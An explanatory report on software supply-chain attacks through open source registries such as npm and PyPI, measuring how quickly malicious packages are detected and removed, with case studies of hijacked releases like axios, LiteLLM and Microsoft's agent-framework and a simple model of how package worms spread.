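# How Fast Malicious Packages Are Found and Removed from Open Source Registries

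## How package registries work and how malicious code enters them

An open source registry is a public server that stores software packages and sends them to the programs that install them. The largest is npm, which hosts JavaScript packages and belongs to GitHub, the code-hosting company. Python programmers use the Python Package Index, or PyPI, which the non-profit Python Software Foundation runs. Almost anyone can open an account on either and publish code that other people's computers may install minutes later. Most of that code is harmless, but some is malicious, meaning that its publisher built it to harm whoever installs it, often by stealing passwords and access keys. In April 2026 GitHub said that npm received over 30,000 packages a day and that hundreds of them contained malicious code.

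A package is a bundle of code that does some job, such as drawing charts or sending web requests, so that other programmers don't have to write it themselves. The people who look after a package, called its maintainers, publish a new numbered version whenever they change it. Most packages need other packages to work, called dependencies, which usually have dependencies of their own.

### From a typed command to running code

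Suppose a developer types `npm install eslint` to install eslint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. The name npm covers both the registry and the installer program on the developer's machine. The installer sends the name "eslint" to the registry and gets back a list of eslint's versions, with the dependencies of each. Since the developer named no version, the installer takes the one the maintainers have marked as the latest. It then looks up that version's dependencies, and their dependencies in turn, until it has every package it needs. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2021), a study of npm, PyPI and the Ruby language's registry, RubyGems, reports that eslint depends on over 100 packages, directly or indirectly. The developer is now relying on the maintainers of all these packages, most of whom the developer has never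 heard of.

The installer downloads an archive for each package and unpacks it into the project's folder. For most of npm's history, this was also when strangers' code first ran, through install scripts, which are commands that publishers attach to packages for the installer to run. Some packages need these scripts to compile C or C++ code on the machine where it will run. npm let every direct and indirect dependency run them, although *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) points out that very few packages need them. A script runs with the same rights as the person who started the installation, so it can read that person's files and saved credentials.

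In July 2026, GitHub reversed the default in version 12 of the npm installer, so that scripts from dependencies and the automatic compiling step run only if the project has explicitly allowed them (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the installer otherwise skips the script, prints a warning and finishes the job. Gooding, who writes for the security company Socket, adds that almost every worm and credential stealer on npm since late 2025 had run at install time, so the change removes the path that attackers were using. However, the new default is in the installer rather than the registry, so a machine with an older installer still runs every script. A package that does nothing at install time can also act later, when the developer starts a program that loads it.

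Python packages can also run code during installation. The publisher chooses whether to upload a package as a ready-built "wheel" or as source code that the user's machine must build. Unpacking a wheel doesn't run the package's code, but building from source does, commonly through a file named `setup.py`. *CHASE* (Toda and Mori, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 87.6% of malicious PyPI packages act either at installation or when a program first imports them. The figure combines the two cases, so it doesn't show how many attacks would fail if Python stopped running code at install time.

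### Version ranges and lockfiles

Developers choose which packages to add, but they often don't choose the exact code that gets installed, because of how projects record dependencies. Version numbers usually have three parts, as in 2.3.1, and by convention a change in the last two parts should break nothing. When a developer adds a package, npm therefore records a range by default, such as `^2.3.1`, which means 2.3.1 or anything newer below 3.0.0. If the maintainers publish 2.3.2, a server that installs the project from scratch five minutes later gets the new version. Security fixes reach people who aren't paying attention this way, and a malicious release reaches them just as fast.

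A lockfile prevents new releases from entering a build automatically. The installer generates this file, which lists the exact version of every package in the dependency tree along with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the archive's contents. While the lockfile is in place, the installer fetches only those versions and rejects any archive whose hash differs.

Lockfiles provide only partial protection. Developers eventually update them, by hand or through a bot that proposes updates, and an update made while a malicious version is available can pin that version. A package's own lockfile normally doesn't apply to people who install the package, so their installs resolve its dependency ranges again. One-off installs on a laptop usually don't use a lockfile.

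On PyPI, pinning a package's version number without its hash used to leave users exposed to files added later. One version of a package can include several files, for different operating systems and releases of Python, and maintainers, or anyone who had stolen their access, could add more long after publishing it. In July 2026, PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old. The idea had stalled since 2024 because some projects relied on the old behaviour, but discussion restarted after attackers hijacked LiteLLM and Telnyx, two popular Python packages, in March 2026. A database query then showed that the restriction would affect few packages: only 56 of the top 15,000 had added a file for the newest Python more than 14 days after a release. According to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026), its staff knew of no attacker who had used the gap and attributed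 this to attackers not having noticed it.

### New names and stolen ones

To distribute malicious code through a registry, an attacker has to publish it under a name that someone's installer will request. One way is to register a new name. A new malicious package has no existing users, so its publisher depends on someone else's mistake. In typosquatting, the classic form, the attacker registers a near-misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for someone to mistype it. Ruohonen and Saddiqa (2025), in *A Time Series Analysis of Malware Uploads to Programming Language Ecosystems*, treat typosquatting as one type of name confusion attack. They also report a newer concern that language models sometimes invent plausible package names, which an attacker could then register.

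People can also install a malicious package without mistyping anything. A tutorial or a company's setup guide may tell readers to install a package that nobody has registered, perhaps because it exists only on the company's private server or in another language's registry. The command fails until somebody registers the name, and then it installs whatever that person uploaded. The 2021 study of the three registries documents attackers taking names that are popular in one registry and registering them in another. Not everyone who registers such names is a criminal, which makes malicious packages harder to count. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* describes bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting security holes, publishing test packages to npm every day to find out whether companies' internal names are exposed.

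Attackers can also take over a package that people already trust. A hijacked release is a malicious version of an existing legitimate package, which the attacker publishes with stolen or misused access. An early case was eslint-scope, a component of eslint with millions of weekly downloads that was part of the install described above. An attacker used a hijacked release of it to steal credentials from developers who had installed it without misspelling anything.

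Attackers get that access in several ways. Many attacks begin with phishing emails to maintainers, according to GitHub's July 2026 account of recent incidents. Others go through the automated pipeline that builds and publishes a package, which is how cryptocurrency-mining code got into ultralytics, a well-known image-recognition package, in December 2024. Sometimes the owner hands the package over to a stranger who offers to maintain it.

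The two routes differ most in how quickly they reach victims. A new package spreads only as people install it by mistake, one at a time. A hijacked release starts with all the users of the real package, and version ranges deliver it to many of them automatically, so each hour of its exposure window (the time from publication until the registry stops serving it) is likely to do far more harm. An attacker can also combine the two routes. In 2026, a hijacked release of axios, a JavaScript package for web requests, listed a newly created malicious package among its dependencies, so installers fetched both. A worm spreads itself by using credentials stolen from one victim to publish itself in further packages. Shai-Hulud did this in September 2025, and GitHub then removed more than 500 npm packages, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025).

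### Who is involved

Maintainers publish packages to a registry, and developers install them from it. People who use the apps and websites built with those packages never deal with the registry and have no say in which packages it distributes.

Much of the installing is automated. Build systems rebuild a piece of software whenever its code changes, and often download every dependency again each time. *How AWS Powers PyPI and the PSF* (PyPI, 2026) reports over six billion requests a day. In that post, the Python Software Foundation's director of engineering writes that package repositories were built on the assumption that a person would run an install command a certain number of times a day, and that this assumption no longer holds. The post names AI agents that install packages on someone's behalf as one source of the growth. A build server installs whatever satisfies the project's version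 range, even when an odd name or an unexpected new version might have made a person pause.

Outside scanners, some run by security companies and others by individuals, examine new packages as they appear and report suspicious ones. Registry staff assess the reports and remove packages or quarantine them, which reversibly blocks installation. Registries have few such staff. At PyPI, one and a half full-time employees handle feature development, maintenance and the rising volume of security reports, and one more handles support requests.

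### Publishing first and checking afterwards

Most registries have published packages first and checked them afterwards. In 2021, researchers found little or no review before publication on npm, PyPI or RubyGems. Among more than a million packages, they identified 339 malicious ones that nobody had reported, 291 of them on RubyGems, and the registries confirmed 278 of the 339. Open VSX, a registry of extensions for code editors, also relied on checks after publication. In the Eclipse Foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX*, its operators concluded that this approach does not scale as volume grows, and announced plans to check extensions before publication.

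npm has now left this group. Since its announcement of 28 July 2026, GitHub scans each new npm package before anyone can install it, and then releases it, holds it for manual review or blocks it. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) gives the usual delay as about five minutes, and 15 or more at busy times. GitHub was already scanning every version in April, but after publication, and a person confirmed each detection before the company acted.

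PyPI also tightened its upload checks in 2026, but they test whether an archive follows the packaging standards, and a malicious package can follow them. In a 2026 forum thread on staged releases, *Pre-Pep*, one participant said that holding new uploads for a malware scan would require a new way to delay their appearance, and that the current upload protocol probably has no way to notify the publisher of the delay.

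Any check takes a lot of resources at this volume. The fullest recent count comes from the *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) by Sonatype, which sells supply-chain security tools. The daily averages in the last column are calculated from its annual totals.

| Registry | Packages | Releases to date | Releases added in 2025 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 5.59 million | 65.56 million | 11.18 million | about 30,600 |
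| PyPI | 821,300 | 8.85 million | 1.54 million | about 4,200 |

The npm average is close to GitHub's figure of "over 30,000", so that figure must refer to versions, not new package names. Sonatype counted about 750,000 new npm names in 2025, or some 2,050 a day. Roughly one release in fifteen therefore creates a new package, and the rest update existing ones. Attackers caused some of the growth. Sonatype attributes 171,740 malicious npm packages to self-replicating campaigns within a few months. If all of those had new names, they would make up nearly a quarter of the new names in 2025.

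The PyPI figures are less certain. piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) found 736,344 packages with at least one version in March, well below Sonatype's total from two months earlier. For new projects in 2025, PyPI (2025) reports just over 130,000, while Sonatype reports 214,800. Sonatype may still be counting packages that PyPI has since deleted, which would explain both gaps, but this is a guess. PyPI's own count of new projects seems more reliable.

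Uploads to PyPI are increasing. At a Python conference in spring 2026, PyPI's safety engineer, Mike Fiedler, said the registry gets between 8,000 and 24,000 new projects a month, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. The 2025 average was about 11,000 a month. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026) reports that new versions per week have risen 30% since 2025. Its author, who runs an outside scanner, blames AI-written code for the increase.

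## How long malicious packages stay available

The exposure window of a malicious version has three parts. The first, time to detection, runs from publication until someone identifies the version as malicious. The second, the reporting delay, lasts from then until the finder tells the registry. It can be seconds if an outside scanner sends its reports automatically, or days if a researcher wants to study the code first. The third, time to takedown, runs from the first report until the registry stops serving the version.

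The split between detection time and removal time matters because different people are responsible for each part. A package may stay available for a month because nobody noticed it, in which case better scanning would have helped, or because a report about it sat in the registry's inbox, in which case the registry needed more people reading reports.

### How the parts differ

The attack on axios on 31 March 2026 lasted about three hours, according to OpenSourceMalware's *axios attacker strikes again*. npm removed the malicious versions at 03:15 UTC, so the first must have appeared shortly after midnight. Outside detections began around the time the attacker published another, 0.30.4. One of the project's collaborators contacted npm at 01:38, about an hour and a half before the removal.

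npm therefore took 97 minutes to act on the collaborator's report, slightly over half of the exposure window. Detection and reporting together took the other 80 minutes or so. If one of the outside scanners had alerted npm before the collaborator did, the reporting delay was shorter and the takedown slower than these figures suggest. The malicious package that the attacker had added to axios as a dependency stayed up for another 14 minutes, so a single attack can have several exposure windows.

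Malicious packages are sometimes removed before a security company detects them. On 16 August 2026, somebody published forty npm packages between 02:48 and 02:56 UTC, and all of them were gone by 04:12. The security company CloudSEK puts the exposure window at about 84 minutes. It catalogued the campaign the next day, so its time to detection was longer than the exposure window. CloudSEK could still date the packages because npm keeps a short record of each withdrawn package, with times precise to the second. A file belonging to the attack was still available on GitHub on the evening of 17 August, more than a day after the last package was gone.

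### What studies up to 2024 found

Early research started from lists of known attacks. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) gathered 174 malicious packages from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, dating from November 2015 to November 2019. It took publication dates from Libraries.io, which monitors releases across registries, and discovery dates from the advisories and incident reports that disclosed each attack. The time from publication to disclosure can differ from the time a package was available, because a registry may delete a package weeks before anyone writes about it or leave it up for weeks afterwards.

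The method also favours packages that stayed available longer. Ohm and colleagues included only packages whose code they could obtain. The registries had usually already deleted the code, so the researchers recovered what they could from mirrors, internet archives and research collections. A mirror, which is another organisation's copy of a registry, picks up new packages at intervals, so it misses any that are published and removed between two updates.

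Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the same problem on a larger scale in *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild*. They listed 23,425 malicious packages from ten ecosystems, including npm and PyPI, but couldn't get the code for over 60% of them. One explanation they offer is that registries removed many packages before mirrors had copied them. A study that needs the code will therefore underrepresent packages that registries removed quickly.

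For *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, the 2021 study, researchers copied npm, PyPI and RubyGems, ran automated checks on each package's description, source code and behaviour when installed and run, and inspected the suspicious ones by hand. By the time of publication, the registries had removed all 7 of the malicious packages the researchers reported on PyPI and 87% of those on RubyGems, but only 19 of the 41 on npm. The low npm figure doesn't prove that npm was slow. The researchers also complain that registries had no clear policy on where user tracking ends and information theft begins, so npm's staff may have looked at some of the 22 remaining packages and disagreed that they were malicious.

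The researchers then added 312 malicious packages that others had already reported. In the combined set, 20% had persisted for over 400 days and had more than 1,000 downloads. This figure probably overstates how long a typical malicious package lasted, because a one-off search is much more likely to find a long-lived package than a short-lived one. The search can find a package uploaded 400 days earlier if it is still available, but it misses any that were already removed. The 339 new finds would therefore look long-lived even if registries were removing most malicious packages within hours.

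The search found more malicious packages than the 312 the researchers had collected from all earlier reports, which shows how many had been missed. But most of the new ones were on RubyGems, where only 15 cases had been known.

A developer whose installer points to a PyPI mirror may be able to install a malicious package long after PyPI has deleted it. In *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that over 72% of reported malicious packages remained on PyPI mirrors for an extended period after their discovery. On the mirror at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the share was as high as 89%. These percentages are probably too high for malicious packages in general, since the researchers collected much of their sample from mirrors.

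The Go programming language has a similar problem. Go programmers usually publish their packages, called modules, as GitHub repositories, and Go's installer normally fetches them through a proxy server that keeps its own copies. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) examined a campaign of malicious modules whose GitHub repositories had disappeared, and found that modules often remained available from the proxy long afterward. For 390 modules, the researchers could establish this order of events because they had confirmed that the repository was gone before they requested the module from the proxy.

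### Why attackers keep coming back with the same code

Removing a package rarely ends a campaign. Zhou and colleagues describe a cycle in which an attacker releases a package, someone detects it, the registry removes it, and the attacker changes something and releases it again. The registry won't accept the removed package again, so the easiest change is to give it a new name.

To see how often attackers did this, the researchers sorted 6,320 packages into 116 groups with similar source code. The average group had 137 packages on PyPI and about 18 on npm. In most groups, the first and last packages appeared within days of each other. A typical attacker seems to upload many near-copies in a short burst and then stop, or at least move on to different code.

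Zhou and colleagues conclude that attackers mostly reuse known behaviour, which is partly why today's detection tools work well. The first claim is convincing for the packages people have caught, but we can't infer much about the rest, because a package entered the dataset only after somebody had recognised it as malicious. The researchers partly concede this when they write that more sophisticated attacks have yet to emerge "or be detected".

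They also infer that registries remove malicious packages quickly, since most releases in their groups had no downloads or just one. But the researchers didn't time the removals, and low download numbers are equally consistent with lack of interest. A package whose name nobody types can stay on a registry for months without being downloaded.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies point to short exposure windows, at least for the kinds of package they cover. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 that used hijacked releases, which the next section covers. The attacks involved 41 malicious releases, with removal times taken from advisories and from accounts written after the attacks. A rule that ignored every version less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41. Because such a rule keeps out only versions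 that are removed before they are a day old, about 88% of these releases were available for less than a day.

That is probably faster than for malicious packages in general, because many people could notice a sudden change in a widely used package. Santos-Grueiro also could only use attacks documented well enough to reconstruct, and took only one or two packages from each campaign that hit many packages.

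*MalGuard* (2025), a paper about a scanner of the same name, provides the best recent evidence for newly uploaded packages on PyPI. The researchers collected all 64,348 packages uploaded between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. The scanner flagged 144, and the researchers manually confirmed 113 as malicious and reported them. PyPI had removed 109 of these by 21 January 2025, according to the paper.

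The researchers don't give removal times, but the dates limit how long a package could have been available. A package uploaded no earlier than 21 December and removed by 21 January was on PyPI for at most 31 days. However, the removal count is dated a week before the end of the collection period, so at least one of the dates is probably wrong. If the researchers counted removals in February instead, the limit could be closer to two months.

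This design is better than a one-off search of everything on a registry because it starts from the uploads of a fixed period, so it doesn't over-represent old packages. It can still miss packages that disappeared before the crawler reached them. An ideal study would record every upload within minutes, then check daily for a year or more which packages were still available.

### Packages that stayed up for years

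A few malicious packages last far longer than any in these recent samples. Toda and Mori describe one on PyPI that stole Amazon Web Services credentials. It was uploaded in March 2021, and nobody exposed it until November 2024. By then it had 37,100 downloads, fewer than 30 a day, which may partly explain why it attracted so little attention.

npm has had similar cases. Two security companies gave the name MALFEX to a campaign by what appears to be one person, who began publishing on npm in August 2023. Ahmed (2026), in *MALFEX npm Attack Spreads Windows RAT, Steals Discord and Browser Data*, reported on it on 30 September 2026, and more coverage followed in October. The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) counts 12 packages by this person, eight of them malicious. A single package, function-flag, accounts for 37,419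 of the downloads, about 92%.

function-flag first appeared on npm in July 2024, and its latest version came out on 4 August 2025. On 7 October 2026, a week after the first news coverage, function-flag and two other malicious packages from the campaign were still on npm. By then, function-flag had been available for over two years and its latest version for 14 months.

Almost all of that time was spent on detection, whereas in the axios attack npm's response took more than half of a three-hour window. The week after 30 September also suggests a slow takedown, although the date npm first received a report isn't public. npm began scanning packages before publication almost a year after function-flag's last version was published, and checking new uploads doesn't catch malicious packages already on a registry.

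In the same month, The Hacker News' *MALFEX npm Package 'imgdecode' Hides Shellcode Loader in Windows Native Addon* (2026) linked another package to the campaign, so the count of eight was too low. MALFEX is not the only long-running operation. The security company Checkmarx suspects that another npm publisher, who targeted cryptocurrency developers, had been active unnoticed since 2021.

### Why averages mislead

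Registries remove most malicious packages within hours or days, but a few stay up for years, so the mean exposure window is much longer than the median. For example, if ten removed packages had exposure windows of 1, 2, 2, 4, 6, 10, 24, 48, 240 and 12,000 hours (500 days), the median would be 8 hours and the mean about 51 days.

The ten windows add up to 12,337 hours, so the mean is 1,234 hours, or about 51 days. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth values, 6 and 10, so it is 8 hours. Nine of the ten packages were gone within ten days, so the 51-day mean is misleading for almost all of them. Without the 500-day package, the mean would drop to 37 hours. The mean is still useful for some purposes, such as estimating total harm. If people install each package at a steady rate, total harm depends on total time available, and the 500-day package accounts for 97% of that time.

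Adding two malicious packages that nobody has caught, one on the registry for 100 days so far and the other for 300, raises the median from 8 hours to 17. With twelve packages, the median is halfway between the sixth and seventh values, 10 and 24 hours. It will stay at 17 hours however long the two packages last, because both are already past the middle of the list. The mean can't be calculated until they are removed, but based on their ages so far, it is at least 76 days.

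The median is reliable here because only two packages are uncaught. If ten were uncaught, all at least 100 days old, more than half of the twenty packages would have lasted at least that long, and the median would rise from 8 hours to over 100 days. How far to trust a published median therefore depends on how many malicious packages remain undetected, which nobody knows.

Studies based on detected packages may miss many malicious ones. In 2026, the security company Panther's detection system found two malicious npm packages that gave the same author email address. Panther searched for other packages with that address and found 25 more. Of the 27, 12 were still live on npm, and Panther had to recover the other 15 from a mirror. Without the shared address, a study based on Panther's detections would have counted only two of the 27.

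By design, some datasets exclude malicious packages that are still available. To avoid including harmless packages by mistake, Zhou and colleagues treated a package as malicious only if the registry had removed it. That is a sensible way to check 23,425 entries without reading them all, but a duration calculated from the dataset would cover only packages that a registry eventually removed.

Average detection times also look too short for recent years, because packages that haven't been found yet aren't counted. If registries always caught half of malicious packages after one day and the other half after two years, a researcher looking back in December 2026 would calculate a mean of about a year for packages published in 2021, but one day for packages published in 2026. Grouping packages by year of discovery causes a different problem. A single old find, such as the AWS credential stealer,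 would make 2024 look like a bad year for detection, when registries had failed to catch the package over the previous three years.

Counts of malicious packages also seem to depend partly on how much attention the subject is getting. Ruohonen and Saddiqa found a median of 37 new malware entries a week in the records they studied, with occasional large spikes. The biggest spikes came at about the same time as spikes in published advisories and articles. Sources also overlap little. In the dataset from Zhou and colleagues, 80% of the packages appeared in only one source's reports, so a researcher who relies on one company's list will miss most of what the others found.

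Large campaigns can also distort figures for how long packages stay available. Zhou and colleagues mention a single attacker who released 5,943 packages on PyPI in a short time. If a registry deletes that many packages at once, thousands of nearly identical short durations enter the data and lower the median, even though the registry's staff may have made only one decision. Counting campaigns instead of packages would avoid this.

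### Publishers who delete their own packages

Some malicious packages are available only briefly because their publishers withdraw them, not because registries act quickly. npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it, and some operators now do this routinely. *Risky Business*, an analysis by the security software vendor Xygeni, describes one operator who published nine npm packages from seven accounts in August 2026 and withdrew eight of them. The first four of the eight stayed up for eight and a half hours on average, and the last four for 33 minutes. The shortest window was 17 minutes.

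Xygeni could tell these cases apart from takedowns because npm's public records show a time of withdrawal and an empty list of maintainers after a publisher withdraws a package. It found seven more packages, from other operators, that their publishers had withdrawn. These were available for a median of about 38 minutes. Four of them came from one campaign that stole browser passwords and Discord credentials. The first stayed up for over four and a half hours, and the next three for between 35 and 38 minutes each.

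Some of these packages may not belong in a count of malicious packages. The operator who published nine of them was distributing a tool for cheating in remotely supervised exams, so the people who installed it wanted it. Those packages also contained a script that could decrypt browser cookies, but Xygeni found no code in them that ran it. Two of the other seven packages only reported back to their publisher from the machine that installed them, and may have been tests by bug bounty hunters.

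Xygeni hypothesizes that operators are deleting their packages sooner because scanners have become faster and can't catch a package that is already gone. The operators may also have been reacting to registry enforcement or learning from one another. Xygeni sells a scanner, so it has a reason to emphasize scanning speed. The timings do fit its hypothesis, though. The password-stealing campaign used nearly the same window three times in a row, which looks more deliberate than coincidental.

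A package that its publisher withdrew after 17 minutes lowers the median as much as one that registry staff removed after 17 minutes, so the median doesn't measure only how fast registries act. Other self-deleted packages are missing from the data because they were gone before anyone looked at them. The nine-package operator might also have escaped a full analysis, but the researchers reconstructed the campaign from a package called eyiouss, which had been on npm since 16 August and was the only one the operator never withdrew.

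## Hijacked releases and worms

People usually find a malicious version of a popular package much sooner than an obscure malicious new package. Most of the hijacked releases that Santos-Grueiro studied were gone within a day, while the AWS credential stealer on PyPI stayed up for more than three and a half years.

One reason is that more people can notice a hijacked release. When attackers hijacked LiteLLM, a Python package for calling language models from different companies, PyPI received 13 reports from users, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). A new package has few users to report it, and it is one of the 700 to 800 new projects that PyPI receives on a typical day. A popular package also has maintainers who know which versions they published, while the only maintainer of a newly created malicious package is the attacker. One of axios's collaborators alerted npm to the hijacked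 release in March 2026.

Investigators can also compare a hijacked release with the versions before it. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) lists several oddities in a malicious version of agent-framework, a Microsoft package that attackers hijacked in November. Microsoft normally publishes a wheel and a source archive together, along with a companion package that has the same version number. The malicious version had only a wheel, with no matching companion and no trace in the project's public code. A new package has no earlier versions to compare, so a scanner has to judge it by its contents and whatever it can learn about the publisher.

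These advantages are smaller for less popular packages. If an attacker hijacks a package with thirty users, there may be nobody watching it, so Santos-Grueiro's figures are weak evidence about small packages.

Hijacked releases of popular packages don't last long, but they can do far more harm than malicious packages that stay up for much longer. Developers and build servers downloaded the malicious LiteLLM versions more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours. function-flag, the most downloaded package in the MALFEX campaign, took over two years to reach 37,419 downloads. The gap is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference in harm, even though downloads are not the same as victims.

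### The attack on agent-framework

Microsoft's agent-framework is a toolkit for building AI agents. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the package is downloaded from PyPI about 190,000 times a month. The last legitimate version before the attack, 1.26.0, came out on 12 November 2026.

At 20:35 UTC on 17 November, somebody uploaded a malicious version of agent-framework, 1.26.1. It stole credentials whenever Python started in an environment where it was installed, even if no program there used the package. PyPI quarantined it at 21:06. At 21:08 the attacker uploaded another credential stealer as version 1.26.2, and PyPI quarantined that at 21:16. The quarantine times come from Cornelißen (2026), in *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert*, who cites the security company StepSecurity.

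Other companies put the end of the attack slightly later. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* gives roughly 21:20. Wiz, the company that published Read's analysis, found both versions unavailable as of 21:30, though that may be when somebody checked. Endor Labs reports that by 21:13 PyPI had removed 1.26.1 and was offering 1.26.2 as the latest release. This fits StepSecurity's times, which have 1.26.1 available for 31 minutes and 1.26.2 for eight.

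Endor Labs also says it detected each version within three minutes of publication. It sells malware detection, so it has a reason to advertise a fast result, but three minutes is plausible for an automated scanner. If the claim is right, at least 28 of the first version's 31 minutes came after detection and were spent on reporting it to PyPI and on PyPI's response, in unknown proportions. The second takedown was much faster, probably because people were already watching the package and knew what to look for.

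By quarantining 1.26.1, PyPI stopped people from installing that version, but the attacker could still publish under Microsoft's name and made a second upload. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* calls this the most important detail of the story. To end the attack at 21:06, PyPI would also have had to block new uploads to the project or cancel whatever credentials the attacker was using.

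Cancelling credentials is hard when nobody knows which ones the attacker has. Read could not confirm the root cause on the day. StepSecurity reported that somebody had created a new maintainer account shortly before the uploads and added it to the project, though Cornelißen notes that no other source had confirmed this. If StepSecurity is right, the attacker could do more than publish, and cancelling one stolen token might not have been enough. Blocking all uploads avoids this problem, but it also stops the real maintainers from publishing a clean version until they have proved who they are.

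Microsoft took the project's GitHub repository offline. Taylor (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, confirmed on 25 November that the uploads were unauthorized and that the malicious code had never been in the repository, but did not explain how the attacker got in. Microsoft would keep the repository offline until it was confident that restoring it was safe. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026), published on 1 December, gave no reopening date.

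Taylor also warned that removing a version from PyPI does not remove copies people have already downloaded. These can survive in container images, caches and companies' internal mirrors.

Attackers had targeted another Microsoft project, durabletask, twice earlier in the year. On 19 May, somebody with a stolen publishing token uploaded three malicious versions to PyPI, at 16:19, 16:49 and 16:54 UTC, according to SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI*. On 5 June, an attacker used the same contributor account to add malicious code to the project's GitHub repository, StepSecurity reports. Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in an automated sweep that lasted 105 seconds. Read found no link between the durabletask and agent-framework attacks.

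### Comparing the response times

The table compares agent-framework with three packages hijacked in March 2026. The LiteLLM and Telnyx figures come from PyPI, which published durations but not clock times. The axios times come from OpenSourceMalware's account, which gives only an approximate publication time.

| Hijacked release | Published (UTC) | First known alarm | Blocked | Who raised the alarm |
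|---|---|---|---|---|
| axios (npm) | 31 March, shortly after midnight | 01:38, about 80 minutes later | 03:15, after about 3 hours | A project collaborator, with outside scanners detecting it earlier |
| LiteLLM (PyPI) | March | After 1 h 19 min | After 2 h 32 min | Users, with 13 reports in all |
| Telnyx (PyPI) | March | After 1 h 45 min | After 3 h 42 min | Reporters whom PyPI trusts triggered the block |
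| agent-framework 1.26.1 (PyPI) | 17 November, 20:35 | Within 3 minutes | 21:06, after 31 minutes | Endor Labs detected it |
| agent-framework 1.26.2 (PyPI) | 17 November, 21:08 | Within 3 minutes | 21:16, after 8 minutes | Endor Labs detected it |

For LiteLLM and Telnyx, the alarm is the first report to PyPI, but for agent-framework it is a company's own detection, which may have come some time before PyPI received a report.

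In the three March attacks, the malicious releases were available for about as long before the first report as after it. LiteLLM stayed up for 72 minutes after the first report, axios for 97 and Telnyx for 117. Even if someone had reported each release immediately, it would probably have stayed up for more than an hour, unless registry staff had responded faster to the earlier report.

PyPI took longer to block Telnyx than to block LiteLLM, even though the Telnyx quarantine was automatic. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from people it trusts, and enough weight triggers a quarantine without a staff decision. PyPI does not explain the delay. Perhaps the trusted reporters were slow to look at the package, in which case automating the last step would have saved little time.

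One attack can't establish that PyPI became several times faster between March and November. The agent-framework attack took place on a Tuesday afternoon in US time, when many of the people who might respond were at work, while the axios attack began on a Monday evening. Attackers choose when to publish, so a registry's response time during its slowest hours may matter more than its average response time.

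### How a worm spreads

An attacker needs credentials to hijack a package, and can then use the hijacked release to steal more. In the March attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx, attackers obtained the tokens for publishing both packages by first compromising Trivy, a tool that checks software for security holes. PyPI describes a cycle in which stolen tokens lead to more hijacked packages for as long as the malicious code keeps finding new credentials.

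A worm hijacks packages automatically. When a developer or a build server installs a malicious version, the malware searches the machine for credentials that can publish packages. It uses them to find the packages the victim can change, then publishes a malicious version of each. Users of those packages install the new versions, many of them automatically because their projects accept a range of versions, and the process repeats on their machines.

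Popular packages make good starting points for a worm because many of their users maintain packages too. Most people who install a package don't publish any, so the worm can't spread further from their machines, though the attacker may still profit from the passwords found there.

### When a worm dies out

A worm spreads by adding malicious versions to the packages it infects. It dies out if each infected package leads to fewer than one new infection on average before the registry removes the malicious version. If the average is above one, each round of infections is larger than the last. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for diseases.

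The average number of new packages that a worm poisons through each poisoned package is the product of four quantities: installs per hour, the share of installs that give the worm a working publishing credential, the number of new packages it can poison with each credential, and the exposure window in hours.

Suppose a typical poisoned package gets 40 installs an hour, one install in 100 yields a credential, and each credential gives the worm access to five packages it has not yet reached. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) Each poisoned package then causes 40 × 0.01 × 5 = 2 new ones an hour, so the break-even exposure window is 30 minutes. The table shows what happens if the worm starts with ten packages.

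| Exposure window | New packages caused by each one | Total poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.5 | 20 |
| 27 minutes | 0.9 | 100 |
| 60 minutes | 2 | 310 after four rounds, and still doubling |

Suppose a worm starts with ten packages, and each compromises two more per hour on average until the registry removes it. If removal takes 15 minutes, the ten packages compromise five more, those compromise 2.5 on average, and so on, for a total approaching 20. When each package compromises fewer than one other on average, the total is the starting number divided by one minus that average, so a 27-minute window gives 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. Small gains in speed matter a great deal near 30 minutes, the point at which each package compromises one more on average. Cutting the window from 27 minutes to 15 reduces the total by four fifths, while a registry that takes an hour doesn't stop the worm.

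Real worms don't follow this arithmetic exactly. One credential may give access to a single neglected package and another to several hundred, so a worm that is below the threshold on average can still spread rapidly if it reaches a machine with a powerful credential early on. Growth also slows as the worm runs out of packages it hasn't poisoned, and scanners detect it faster once they can recognize its code.

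The condition also assumes that the worm uses a stolen credential before the registry removes the package that stole it. This is true of a worm that republishes itself immediately, but its operator can keep a copy of the credential and use it days later, after the registry has removed every malicious version. To prevent this, the registry or the credential's owner also has to revoke the credential.

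Defenders can target any of the four quantities. Turning off install scripts by default, as npm's installer now does, means fewer installs yield a credential. A cooldown reduces installs in the first hours after a release. Maintainers can limit each credential to one package, so that a stolen one lets the worm spread to fewer packages.

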